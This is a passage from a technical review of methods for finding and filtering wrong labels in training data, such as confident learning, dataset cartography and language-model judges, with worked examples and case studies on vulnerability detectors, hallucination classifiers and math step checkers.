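2. Train a model on nine folds and use it to score the tenth. Repeat this until every example has a score from a model that did not train on it.
3. Calculate each example's loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the example's label.
4. Sort the examples by loss, and review or remove those at the top.

A model that has trained on an example may have memorised its label, even if the label is wrong. Klie and colleagues compared 18 detection methods on nine datasets and found that scoring examples with a model that had trained on them substantially reduced the share of wrong labels detected.

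*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* found that this simple ranking had an area under the precision-recall curve 9 to 36 points higher than that of more complicated methods built on weaker models. Models with a lower loss on the task were also more precise at finding wrong labels.

Loss ranking tends to miss mistakes that follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern from the other nine folds and gives the wrong labels a low loss. The same paper tested this on tweets, using real disagreements between annotators as the wrong labels. Randomly flipped labels had distinctly high losses, but the losses of human mistakes overlapped with those of correct labels. As the researchers added harder human mistakes, models appeared to improve on test data with the same kind of noise but got worse on clean test data.

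### Confident learning

A ranking doesn't show how many examples to remove. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimates that number from the same held-out probabilities.

| Item | Label | Probability of "error" | Probability of "clean" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Error | 0.82 | 0.18 | Keep |
| B | Error | 0.48 | 0.52 | Keep |
| C | Error | 0.05 | 0.95 | Remove, probably clean |
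| D | Clean | 0.47 | 0.53 | Remove, probably faulty |
| E | Clean | 0.20 | 0.80 | Keep, but don't count |
| F | Clean | 0.05 | 0.95 | Keep |
| G | Clean | 0.05 | 0.95 | Keep |
| H | Clean | 0.03 | 0.97 | Keep |

The threshold for each class is the average probability of that class among the items with that label. For "error" it is (0.82 + 0.48 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.45, and for "clean" it is 0.84. An item counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. An item that reaches both thresholds counts only as a member of the more probable class, and an item that reaches neither, like item E, is left out of the count.

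Separate thresholds change the decision for B and D. The model gives them "error" probabilities of 0.48 and 0.47, so a rule that followed the more probable class would remove B and keep D. But those probabilities are high for this dataset. Separate thresholds are useful when errors are rare, because a model may then give low probabilities even to real errors.

The counts can also be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. One of the three "error" labels looks wrong, as does one of the four "clean" labels that were counted. Scaling the second figure up to all five "clean" labels gives 1.25, so about 2.25 of the eight labels (28%) are probably wrong. After removing C and D, the method weights each remaining "error" example by about 1.6 in training and each "clean" one by about 1.3. This restores the estimated balance between the classes, but it can't bring back a kind of error that the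 filter has removed entirely.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning can find every wrong label exactly, even when the model's probabilities are somewhat off. The proof assumes class-conditional noise, so it doesn't cover a labeller whose mistakes fall mostly on hedged answers. In the comparison by Klie and colleagues, the cruder method of flagging every label that differed from the model's prediction had an average F1 of 0.49 across the nine datasets, against 0.39 for confident learning. On film reviews with real mistakes, both scored only 0.33.

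### Dataset cartography

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta et al. (2020) look for wrong labels during a single training run. After each pass through the data, they record the probability the model assigns to each example's label. The average over all passes is the example's "confidence", and the standard deviation is its "variability". An example with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 is easy to learn, one with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 is ambiguous, and one with 0.1 throughout is hard to learn. Examples with wrong labels tend to be in the hard-to-learn group.

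To turn this into a filter, the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the flipped ones by their confidence scores. The classifier was perfect on these artificial mistakes. It flagged only 31 of the roughly 40,000 original puzzles. When two of the researchers checked samples by hand, they found that 67% of the flagged puzzles and 13% of the unflagged ones were mislabelled or ambiguous. If the samples were typical, the filter caught about 20 doubtful labels and missed about 5,000, but these totals are very rough because each sample contained at most 50 puzzles.

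Hard and ambiguous examples can also be the most useful. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on different thirds of WinoGrande and tested them on a separate set of puzzles. Models trained on the most ambiguous third reached 87.6% accuracy and those trained on the hardest third reached 87.2%, compared with 86.0% for the full set and 83.9% for the third with the highest confidence. A filter that removes all low-confidence examples may therefore throw away valuable ones along with the mistakes.

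### A language-model judge

A language model can also check labels without training on the dataset. The developer gives it an item, the label and a definition of an error, and asks whether the label is right. Because the model has not learned from these labels, it may catch systematic mistakes that the other methods miss. But it also makes mistakes, as when Fujikawa and Sato's judge model rejected correct but hedged answers. And it can't check a label that depends on information it doesn't have, such as how the rest of a program uses a function.

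How a model is asked to judge an example affects how well it filters. In an example from *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024), GPT-3.5 rated answers from 1 to 5 and gave a 4 to both a wrong answer and a right one. Chen and Mueller's method, which told the two apart, has the model answer the question several times, measures how well those answers agree with the stored one, and combines the result with the model's stated confidence in the stored answer. They used it to clean data for models that write answers, not for error detectors.

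| Method | What it needs | Wrong labels it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | One training run per fold, and a cutoff | Mistakes that follow a pattern |
| Confident learning | One training run per fold | Mistakes that follow a pattern within a class |
| Cartography | One longer training run, and a cutoff | Patterned mistakes and labels the model memorises early |
| Language-model judge | A definition of an error and enough context | Mistakes the judge would make itself |

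Inconsistent labels are especially hard to find. Klie and colleagues examined 293 mistakes in a dataset of names from news stories, where annotators sometimes labelled a sports team as an organisation and sometimes as a place. Of these mistakes, 165 were each found by fewer than a quarter of the methods, and about three quarters of those 165 were inconsistencies. Confident learning found none of the 165. For an error detector, a clearer definition of an error may help more with such labels than a better filter.

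### The filter's own mistakes

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known datasets. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged label, except in the two largest datasets, where workers checked only a sample. They confirmed 51% of the flags on average, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound clips.

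Even 51% may be too high. A flag counted as confirmed if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with the original label, so careless workers could inflate the share of confirmed flags. When *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* repeated two of the checks with stricter controls on the workers, that share fell from 55% to 41% for film reviews and from 73% to 51% for Amazon reviews.

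Some of the false alarms were correct labels on unusual items. One was a photograph labelled "airplane" that showed a runway from inside the cockpit, and another showed only part of an old sewing machine. A filter for code could likewise flag a real bug of an unfamiliar kind.

The filter's precision also depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 "error" labels, half of them wrong, and a filter removes 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It removes 400 wrong labels and 100 right ones, leaving 400 right and 100 wrong. The share of correct labels rises from 50% to 80%. If only 50 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, the same filter would remove 40 wrong labels and 190 right ones.

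The filter removes 100 correct labels, and which ones it removes can matter as much as how many. Suppose 800 of the labels are for common kinds of error and 200 are for rare kinds, with half of each group wrong. The table compares a filter that removes a fifth of the correct labels from each group with one that removes correct labels only from the rare group.

| | Before filtering | Mistakes spread evenly | Mistakes all on rare kinds |
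|---|---|---|---|
| Common kinds, right | 400 | 320 | 400 |
| Common kinds, wrong | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Rare kinds, right | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Rare kinds, wrong | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of labels that are right | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Both filtered sets are 80% correct. But in the last column, the only examples of rare errors are 20 items that contain no error.

### Results on three Russian datasets

In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) compared confident learning with cartography on three Russian text datasets. They trained a language model on each full dataset, on each filtered version, and on versions with the same number of examples removed at random. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores.

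| | Emotions in forum posts | Acceptability of sentences (RuCoLA) | Whether one sentence implies another (TERRa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 49,123 | 8,524 | 2,337 |
| Score with the full set | 0.9353 | 0.6635 | 0.6444 |
| Removed by confident learning | 3.8% | 18.4% | 35.5% |
| Change from the full set | −0.0033 | −0.0373 | +0.0134 |
| Difference from random removal | −0.0005 | +0.0166 | +0.1348 |
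| Removed by cartography | 9.3% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| Change from the full set | −0.0093 | −0.0197 | −0.0003 |
| Difference from random removal | +0.0023 | +0.0141 | +0.0590 |

Filtering didn't help on the largest set, where few labels seemed to be wrong. The only improvement was 0.0134, from confident learning on the smallest and apparently noisiest set. Both methods beat random removal in every case except a virtual tie for confident learning on the largest set, but training on the filtered data usually still gave worse results than training on the full set.

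The improvement on TERRa is weak evidence. The test set has about 290 items, so the gain of 0.0134 corresponds to roughly four items, and each result comes from a single training run. The estimate that 35.5% of the labels were wrong is also doubtful, as Shevchenko and Bruches acknowledge, because models trained on so few examples make many mistakes. Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand.

RuCoLA is the closest of the three to error detection, since the model has to recognise unacceptable sentences, which are the minority. Of the 1,567 examples that confident learning removed, 1,289 (82%) were labelled "unacceptable". For cartography, the share was 94%. Shevchenko and Bruches suggest that annotators found these sentences harder to label. But a filter that treats the rarer class as suspect could also produce this result, and the fall in macro-F1 fits that explanation. They don't report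 precision and recall for each class, so it isn't clear whether the filtered models missed more unacceptable sentences.

### When a weak filter can remove more

A developer with a weak filter might lower its threshold to catch nearly all the bad examples, even though it will also remove many good ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that this can work for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They wanted to limit models' medical knowledge while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology, so they trained a classifier to find medical words and passages and excluded them from what the models learned.

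Removing more text brought the models closer to that goal if they were large enough. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and only part of the rest, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford conclude that even a poor classifier can be a good filter, but their test varied the threshold of their best classifier, so it supports this only indirectly. More aggressive filtering also made the models worse at everything.

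The approach depends on having good examples to spare. Web text contains many explanations of the same biology, but a dataset may contain only a few examples of a particular bug. In the example with 1,000 "error" labels, suppose a lower threshold removes 95% of the wrong labels and 60% of the right ones. The remaining labels are 89% correct, but only 200 of the 500 real errors are left. The same threshold would do less harm to the "clean" labels, because there are thousands of them.

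### Dropping, relabelling and down-weighting

The developer then has to decide what to do with the suspect examples. In the same example, the original filter flags 500 of the 1,000 "error" labels, and 400 of those are wrongly labelled. The next table shows what remains after each treatment, with down-weighting counting each suspect as a quarter of an example.

| Treatment of the 500 suspects | Right "error" labels | Wrong "error" labels | Real errors relabelled "clean" |
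|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Drop | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Relabel "clean" | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Down-weight to 0.25 | 425 | 200 | 0 |

Relabelling has the largest potential benefit and the largest risk. It turns 400 mislabelled items into correct "clean" examples, which may be especially useful because they resemble errors. For instance, a detector that has seen many correct hedged answers is less likely to flag hedging. But relabelling also teaches the detector that 100 real errors are clean. If those errors are of rare kinds, this is worse than dropping them, because a detector with no examples of a rare kind of error might still recognise it from similar errors.

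Automatic relabelling therefore needs a more precise filter than dropping does. Northcutt and colleagues had workers check 1,310 film reviews that confident learning had flagged, and a majority agreed with the suggested new label for only 173 of them (13%). For most of the rest, the original label was correct or the workers were split.

Relabelling did well in Chen and Mueller's experiments. They corrupted 20% of the answers in three training sets and dropped the half of each set with the lowest confidence. A model fine-tuned on the rest proposed new answers for the dropped examples. Chen and Mueller restored an example if the original model was at least 80% confident that the new answer was better. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy after each treatment.

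| Training data | Reading questions (SQuAD) | Emails | Reading questions with arithmetic (DROP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted set | 64.5% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Suspects dropped | 81.5% | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| Some suspects corrected | 81.9% | 56.3% | 73.0% |

Correcting suspect examples always beat dropping them, but part of the advantage may come from restoring examples that the filter should not have removed. The artificial mistakes were also random, such as an unrelated sentence given as the answer, so they are easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong verdict about a bug.

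Down-weighting suspect examples is a compromise for a developer who doesn't trust the filter. In the example, all 100 real errors among the suspects keep some influence, but wrong labels have twice as much influence as they would if the developer dropped the suspects.

### Training on clean data last

Another option is to train on the noisy data first and finish with a small, clean set. The noisy stage exposes the detector to more kinds of error, and the clean stage can correct systematic mistakes and bring the detector's scores closer to the true probabilities.

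Developers of grammar correctors have long trained their systems in stages, because they can generate millions of sentences with artificial mistakes but have far fewer that people have corrected by hand. GECToR, which researchers at the writing-software company Grammarly published in 2020, is a well-known example. It labels each word with the edit it needs, if any, so it has to detect mistakes before it can correct them. Its developers trained it on artificial mistakes, then on real sentences that contained mistakes, and finally on a mixture that included correct sentences. Both precision and recall rose with the later stages. The developers then raised the threshold for making an edit, which increased precision but lowered recall, so part of the total gain in precision came from the threshold, not the training data.

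The mix of examples in the last stage also affects the threshold. If half the clean examples contain errors but only 2% of the items the detector checks in use do, it will tend to flag too many items. The last stage can also weaken what the detector learned earlier about rare errors if the clean set contains no examples of them.

### Using a small labelled set to filter a large one

A developer with some hand-checked labels can use them to train a filter for the rest of the data. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for a model that writes code changes in response to reviewers' comments. The model fixes problems that people have already found and does not detect errors itself, but its developers also had to choose between a small checked dataset and a larger, less reliable one.

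Each training example pairs a comment with the change a programmer made afterwards. In a good pair, the comment clearly asks for a change and the programmer's change does what it asks. Experts selected 2,900 good pairs from about 5,000, and an average of seven contract workers then spent 14 weeks expanding the labelled collection to 18,000 pairs. Meta fine-tuned a small language model on 7,500 of the labelled pairs to tell good pairs from bad ones. This filter produced another 46,000 pairs in less than a day.

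Of 700 other labelled pairs, the filter accepted 75% of the good ones, and 88% of those it accepted were good. These figures and its overall accuracy of 79% imply that about 60% of the pairs were good and that the filter accepted about 15% of the bad ones. Losing a quarter of the good pairs mattered little, because Meta's programmers write tens of thousands of new comments every week. A developer with 200 known errors could not replace the lost examples so easily.

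The model trained on the 2,900 expert-selected pairs exactly reproduced the programmer's change in 63% of 206 test cases, and the one trained on the combined set of about 64,000 did so in 68%, a difference of ten cases. The larger set probably helped, but the second model could also read eight times as much text at once. Maddila and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered data, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from filtering.

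### Protecting recall

To avoid losing real errors, a developer can filter only the examples labelled "clean". This keeps every example labelled "error", and it may remove errors mislabelled "clean" that would teach the detector to miss similar ones. On RuCoLA, it would have limited confident learning to 278 removals instead of 1,567. However, the most suspicious "clean" examples include correct ones that resemble errors, and without them the detector may raise more false alarms. Filtering only "clean" labels also doesn't help if most of the wrong labels found in the audit are "error" labels.

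In that case, the developer can cap the share of examples the filter removes from each kind of error. In the earlier example, the filter that made all its mistakes on rare kinds flagged 180 of the 200 rare labels (90%) but 320 of the 800 common ones (40%). A gap this large is a warning, even before anyone knows which labels are right. A cap of 40% for every kind would limit removals to 80 rare labels and leave at least 20 of the 100 real rare errors in the training set. If the dataset doesn't record the kind of error, the developer can group examples by source or by similar wording.

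A cap also keeps some wrong labels, so it works best when a person reviews the rare suspects. Reading all 180 would recover the 100 real errors and confirm that the other 80 labels are wrong. The audit by Risse and colleagues took half an hour per label, and at that rate the review would take 90 hours. At a base rate of 2%, a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 items to find 100 new errors of any kind, and about 25,000 to find 100 of the rare kinds.

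## Vulnerability detectors: precision gained and recall lost by filtering

Le and Babar, who audited the automatic labels in D2A, also measured how filtering those labels changed detectors' precision and recall. Theirs is one of the few studies to report the two separately, and it tested the detectors on vulnerabilities that people had confirmed. The detectors were simple by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different for newer models.

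### The data and the detectors

D2A finds security fixes in three main steps. It selects commits whose messages contain words such as "issue" or "error", runs a static analyser on the code before and after each change to see whether a warning disappears, and then removes duplicate or irrelevant results. It labels the remaining commits as security fixes. Le and Babar treated the files changed in these commits as vulnerable, apart from test files and files with only cosmetic changes. For comparison, they collected fixes that people had listed in a public vulnerability database or in the projects' security advisories.

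| Files | OpenSSL | FFmpeg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, labelled by people | 141 | 1,441 | 1,582 |
| Vulnerable, labelled automatically | 1,733 | 1,658 | 3,391 |
| Not vulnerable | 18,787 | 54,255 | 73,042 |

The audit had judged 68% of the sampled automatic labels wrong for OpenSSL and 37% for FFmpeg. But automatic labels were plentiful, while checking 195 of the human-labelled files took 90 hours. The automatic labels also covered mostly different vulnerabilities, since only 33 of D2A's 1,585 fixes were on the human list.

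The researchers combined six ways of turning code into numbers with six standard classifiers, such as random forests. The most advanced representation came from CodeBERT, a 2020 language model for code, which they used without further training. A modern detector can already recognize many kinds of vulnerability before fine-tuning, so it might lose less recall when a filter removes a rare example.

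They divided the human-labelled and clean files into five equal parts, each with the same share of vulnerable files. Over five rounds, they rotated the parts used for training, tuning and testing. They added the automatic labels only to the training data, so D2A's mistakes could not distort the test.

The scores may still overstate how well the detectors would do on code from a new project. Le and Babar removed every clean file that had the same name as a file in a security fix, in case it contained an undiscovered flaw. That left no clean file sharing a name with a vulnerable one. Different versions of the same vulnerable file could still appear in both training and test data, so a detector could score well by recognising the file rather than the flaw.

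### What filtering gained and lost

Le and Babar filtered the automatic labels using confident learning, with a model trained on the human-labelled and clean files. On average, the filter kept 36% of the automatic labels for OpenSSL and 60% for FFmpeg. The table shows average results across the detectors. The figures for filtered data are approximate because Le and Babar reported them as percentage changes.

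| Labels used for vulnerable files | OpenSSL precision | OpenSSL recall | FFmpeg precision | FFmpeg recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.833 | 0.374 | 0.914 | 0.699 |
| Human and all automatic | 0.618 | 0.712 | 0.888 | 0.747 |
| Human and filtered automatic | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Adding the automatic labels nearly doubled recall on OpenSSL, even though most of them were wrong. Filtering then recovered most of the lost precision but erased almost a third of the gain in recall. Converting the OpenSSL results into counts per 100 vulnerable files helps show whether that was worthwhile.

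| Labels used for vulnerable files | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 37 | 63 | 8 |
| Human and all automatic | 71 | 29 | 44 |
| Human and filtered automatic | 61 | 39 | 16 |

Filtering avoids about 28 false alarms but misses about 10 more vulnerabilities, so it is worthwhile only if a missed vulnerability is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If a reviewer needs two hours to dismiss a false alarm, a missed vulnerability would have to cause less than about five and a half hours of work. Few security teams would accept that estimate for OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

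F1 nevertheless rose by 8%, as did the study's main measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises all four cells of the two-by-two table. At the unfiltered detectors' average F1 of 0.65, a miss lowers F1 only about 2.1 times as much as a false alarm, so removing 2.7 false alarms for each added miss raises it.

Discarding all the automatic labels would be harder to justify. Compared with the filtered set, using human labels alone avoids about 8 more false alarms but misses about 24 more vulnerabilities. That trade is worthwhile only if a miss does less than a third as much harm as a false alarm.

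These ratios are calculated from averages over many detectors, so a particular detector's ratio could be different. The best OpenSSL detector trained on all the labels had a precision of 0.853 and a recall of 0.851, or about 15 false alarms for every 100 vulnerable files. Even a filter that removed all 15 would have a ratio of only 1.5 if it also caused ten more misses. The ratio also depends on the base rate, which was about 0.7% in the OpenSSL test, and would roughly double if vulnerable files were half as common.

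In FFmpeg, filtering avoided about four false alarms and added about half a miss per 100 vulnerable files. That is a better ratio, about eight false alarms avoided per added miss, but both changes are small. FFmpeg already had ten times as many human-labelled vulnerabilities as OpenSSL, so its detectors depended less on the automatic labels.

### Did the filter remove the wrong labels?

According to Le and Babar, removing wrong labels made the detectors more confident about common vulnerabilities, but the filter also removed rare, real vulnerabilities, which reduced the range of flaws the detectors could find. One of the removed examples was an FFmpeg file in which a buffer overflows only if twice a certain number exceeds 128. In another, from OpenSSL, the vulnerability depended on the return value of a function in a different file.

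The researchers also read samples of the files the filter removed and the files it kept, and these samples give less support to the first half of the explanation. The table shows how many files in each sample were not vulnerable, judged by whether developers had mentioned a security fix.

| | Removed by the filter | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 58 of 68 (85%) | 56 of 68 (82%) |
| FFmpeg | 21 of 68 (31%) | 27 of 68 (40%) |

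For OpenSSL, the labels were almost as likely to be wrong among the files the filter kept as among those it removed. For FFmpeg, the removed labels were, if anything, more accurate than the kept ones. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the difference in OpenSSL runs from −10 to +15 points, so the filter may have improved the labels slightly. But the careful filter in the earlier example, which kept 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, would have produced a difference of about 35 points.

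If the filter kept the average 36% of OpenSSL's automatic labels, the samples imply that it discarded about 160 truly vulnerable files and kept about 110. In that case, more accurate automatic labels cannot explain most of the rise in precision.

The detectors may simply have flagged less. The filter removed only "vulnerable" labels, and classifiers tend to flag fewer items when fewer training examples have that label.

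| Labels used for vulnerable OpenSSL files | Share of all files labelled vulnerable | Flags per 100 truly vulnerable files |
|---|---|---|
| Human and all automatic | 9% | 115 |
| Human and filtered automatic | 4% | 76 |
| Human only | 0.7% | 45 |

Le and Babar also tried two more filters. One removed files that looked more like the average clean file than the average vulnerable one, and the other removed files that the static analyser had not listed in its warning. On OpenSSL, their break-even ratios were about 3.3 and 2.7. If three such different filters have nearly the same trade-off between precision and recall, the number of labels removed may matter more than which ones are removed. Removing the same number at random would have tested this.

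Another possibility is that the filter selected examples similar to the vulnerable files in the test. It had learned from human-labelled files, so it tended to keep automatically labelled ones that resembled them, and the vulnerable files in the test were also human-labelled. This could explain why precision rose on FFmpeg without any sign that the labels had become more accurate. The test would then also underestimate the loss of recall, since it contains few of the unreported vulnerabilities that only D2A found.

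A full precision-recall curve would help show whether filtering did more than raising the threshold would have. Suppose Le and Babar had raised the threshold of the unfiltered OpenSSL detectors until recall fell to 0.61. If precision had then reached 0.80, filtering would have had no advantage over raising the threshold. If precision had reached only 0.70, the filtered detectors would be better at separating vulnerable files from clean ones, whatever the reason. Le and Babar tuned several settings for each classifier, but they don't list the threshold among them.

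Filtering has not always improved results on measures that don't depend on the threshold. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts which apps Google will remove from its store. Removing suspect training labels never raised the model's AUC above the original 0.79. The paper suggests that the suspect apps were difficult cases that the model needed. However, the test labels contained the same kinds of mistake as the training labels, which could have hidden some of the benefit of filtering.

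*AutoRefine* (2026) shows how a filter can appear to clean labels when it is mostly discarding one class. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels on 127 programming tasks and used a language model to filter out doubtful ones. The share of wrong labels fell from 25.2% to 14.0%. But the model removed 20 of the 27 true "fail" labels along with 19 of the 21 false ones, so dropping every "fail" label would have lowered the share about as much. It also kept 10 of the 11 failures that the researchers had relabelled "pass". The remaining data would have given a detector only seven correctly labelled failures to train on.

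The same model did better on 185 code changes labeled by whether programmers had merged or abandoned them. The defects in these changes were often visible in the code. The model set aside 13 of the 24 false "abandoned" labels but only 16 of the 73 true ones. The share of wrong labels across both classes fell by less, from 24.9% to 20.4%, but dropping the same number of labels from each class at random would have left it unchanged.

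### Starting with easy examples

Another way to limit the effect of wrong labels is to train on easy examples first. In *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) score each function's difficulty before every pass through the data. A function is easy if the detector confidently predicts its label and hard if the detector confidently predicts the opposite. Training starts with roughly the easiest tenth of functions and gradually adds harder ones. Mislabelled functions tend to stay out because the detector keeps predicting the opposite label.

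The researchers fine-tuned UniXcoder, a language model for code, with and without this method. The last column gives the change per 100 vulnerable functions.

| Dataset | Share vulnerable | Precision | Recall | Effect of starting with easy examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 6% | 0.854 → 0.947 | 0.878 → 0.841 | 10 fewer false alarms, 4 more misses |
| ReVeal | 10% | 0.333 → 0.389 | 0.549 → 0.478 | 35 fewer false alarms, 7 more misses |
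| Devign | 46% | 0.599 → 0.572 | 0.713 → 0.856 | 16 more false alarms, 14 fewer misses |

The break-even ratio is about 2.8 for Big-Vul, close to the ratio for OpenSSL, and about 4.9 for ReVeal. On Devign, the method raises recall and lowers precision, so it is worthwhile if a miss is worse than about 1.1 false alarms. The test labels came from the same datasets, and the audits described earlier found many mistakes in Big-Vul and Devign, so part of the change may reflect better agreement with wrong labels.

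Cheng and colleagues' method raised F1 in all nine comparisons (three models on three datasets), but recall fell in five of them, even though they conclude that the method reduces missed vulnerabilities. Precision rose for every model on Big-Vul and ReVeal and fell for every model on Devign. Class balance may explain this difference between datasets. When vulnerabilities are rare, most of the easy examples are clean, so a detector trained on them first may learn to flag less code.

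The method's best-looking result comes from OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system. Security experts confirmed 10 of the 11 functions that the new detector flagged (91% precision) and 12 of the 14 that an ordinary fine-tuned UniXcoder flagged (86% precision). The new detector therefore raised one fewer false alarm but found two fewer vulnerabilities. These counts are too small to prove much, but they show how precision can rise through a trade that hardly any security team would want.

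### CleanVul: cleaner labels and higher recall

Filtering can also raise recall. *CLEANVUL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) started with 43,029 function changes from commits that looked like security fixes. In a sample of 487 changes, only 28.7% fixed a vulnerability. Many of the others altered tests or repaired ordinary bugs. One commit was included because its message mentioned an "attack", which was part of a computer game.

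The filter removes changes to test code, then uses a language model to score each remaining change from 0 to 4 for how clearly it fixes a vulnerability. The model's input includes the commit message and the other functions changed in the same commit. The last column below is a rough estimate based on the other figures.

| Minimum score | Functions kept | Really vulnerable | Share of real vulnerabilities kept |
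|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43,029 | 28.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 26,518 | 43.1% | 93% |
| 3 | 8,198 | 90.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% | 50% |

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, another language model for code, on the strictest set and on the uncleaned data. They tested both versions on their own data and on PrimeVul and SVEN, two other collections with fairly reliable labels. Half the functions in each test were vulnerable, so the false-positive rate follows from the reported accuracy and recall.

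| Test set | Recall, uncleaned → cleaned | False-positive rate, uncleaned → cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| CleanVul | 48% → 78% | 28% → 40% |
| PrimeVul | 47% → 67% | 42% → 58% |
| SVEN | 62% → 88% | 58% → 64% |
| Uncleaned data | 44% → 81% | 34% → 68% |

Cleaning made the detector flag more functions, both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. It also improved accuracy on all four tests, so it did more than lower the threshold for flagging a function. Accuracy rose from 52% to 62% on SVEN, but only from 52% to 55% on PrimeVul. The CleanVul test is less independent because the same filter selected both its training and test data.

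The filter discarded about half of the real vulnerabilities, but around 6,000 remained, far more than the few hundred available for OpenSSL. Li and colleagues also paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, which may have protected recall. Removing a doubtful pair removes one "vulnerable" label and one "clean" label, so the filtering should not bias the detector toward predicting "clean".

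Pairing may also explain why the uncleaned data did so badly. If a change only tidied a test, the versions before and after it are equally safe but have opposite labels. Many such pairs would push the detector's scores towards one half, where small random differences between training runs decide what it flags. The results on PrimeVul fit this explanation. Averaged over three runs, the uncleaned detector had a precision of 68%, a recall of 47% and an F1 of only 0.41. A single run with that precision and recall would have an F1 of 0.56, so the runs must have differed widely. The high average precision is therefore weak evidence that the uncleaned data gave a more precise detector.

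When vulnerabilities are rare, the higher recall would bring many more false alarms. At a base rate of 2%, the cleaned detector would raise about 11 more false alarms for each additional vulnerability it found if it performed as it did on SVEN, and about 38 if it performed as it did on PrimeVul. Ordinary code might cause fewer false alarms, because the clean functions in these tests are repaired versions of vulnerable ones and closely resemble them.

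### Safety, hallucination and medical classifiers

Outside software security, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to remove wrong labels from the training data of a content-safety, hallucination or medical-text classifier and report the changes in precision and recall separately. Several studies report a combined score instead.

The closest match on hallucinations is the detector in *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which checks whether a claim is faithful to a source document. Trained on 28,000 filtered examples, it reached an average macro-F1 of 86.4 over 12 tasks, compared with 81.2 when trained on 52,000 unfiltered ones. The filter discarded an example if a language model disagreed with its label, if its written explanation did not help another model predict the label, or if the example did not help with enough other kinds of claim. Leaving out only the label check lowered the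 score to 83.5.

Si and colleagues added the last check because filtering for correct labels can leave too many easy examples. Without the check, the average fell only to 85.0, but the results varied more between tasks. The average alone might not show that the detector had become worse at some kinds of hallucination. Macro-F1 also doesn't distinguish a gain from fewer false alarms from a gain from fewer missed hallucinations.

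In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) filtered training data for video moderation. They kept an example if training on it tended to improve predictions for checked videos in the same category and did not make predictions worse overall. This removed 80% of the violent videos, 57% of the safe ones and 27% of those showing illegal activity. They report that the same model did better when trained on the filtered set than on the original data.

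Two annotators checked 100 of the videos the filter kept and mostly agreed with their labels. The researchers don't report a similar check of the removed videos, so it is unclear how many of those had wrong labels. The finished system's recall for violence was lower than that of the small model it was built from on AI-generated videos (66% against 80%) but higher on real videos (83% against 59%). These figures therefore don't show a consistent effect from the heavy filtering of violent videos.

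*Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) reports precision and recall for each class, but its filter selected informative texts, ranking them by how distinctive their words were, and did not look for wrong labels. Compared with the full training set, each filtered version raised either precision or recall for each class and lowered the other. The changes were under a point for one class and at most about four points for the other. This would be expected if filtering mainly shifted the classifier's threshold for choosing one class over the other.

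The medical evidence concerns measurements of gene activity, not text. *Reliability-enhanced data cleaning in biomedical machine learning using inductive conformal prediction* describes a model that sorts breast cancers into five subtypes. Cleaning the training labels made no significant difference when the researchers had added no noise. When they had added noise, cleaning improved accuracy and macro-F1 in 47 of 48 scenarios. Removing labels more readily worked better, especially when over 40% of them were wrong.

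## Checkers of mathematical reasoning: filtering that finds more errors

Filtering made the OpenSSL detectors flag fewer files because it removed only "vulnerable" labels. Training data for mathematical step checkers often has the opposite problem, with many faulty steps labeled "clean". The checkers therefore learn to miss errors, and cleaning the labels helps them find more.

### How sampling labels a step

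The usual sampling rule has a model continue the solution eight times from a given step. It labels the step "clean" if any continuation reaches the known answer, and "error" otherwise.

A problem that Xie and colleagues discuss shows how both kinds of wrong label can arise. It asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. In outline, the solution reads:

1. 10,101 = 3 × 3,367.
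2. 3,367 = 7 × 481.
3. 481 is prime, so the prime factors are 3, 7 and 481.
4. The sum is 3 + 481 = 484.

Step 3 is wrong, because 481 = 13 × 37, and the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. Suppose one of the eight continuations from step 3 double-checks 481, finds its factors and answers 40. Step 3 then gets a "clean" label. Now suppose all eight continuations from step 2 mistake 481 for a prime. None of them reaches 40, so step 2 gets an "error" label even though it is sound.

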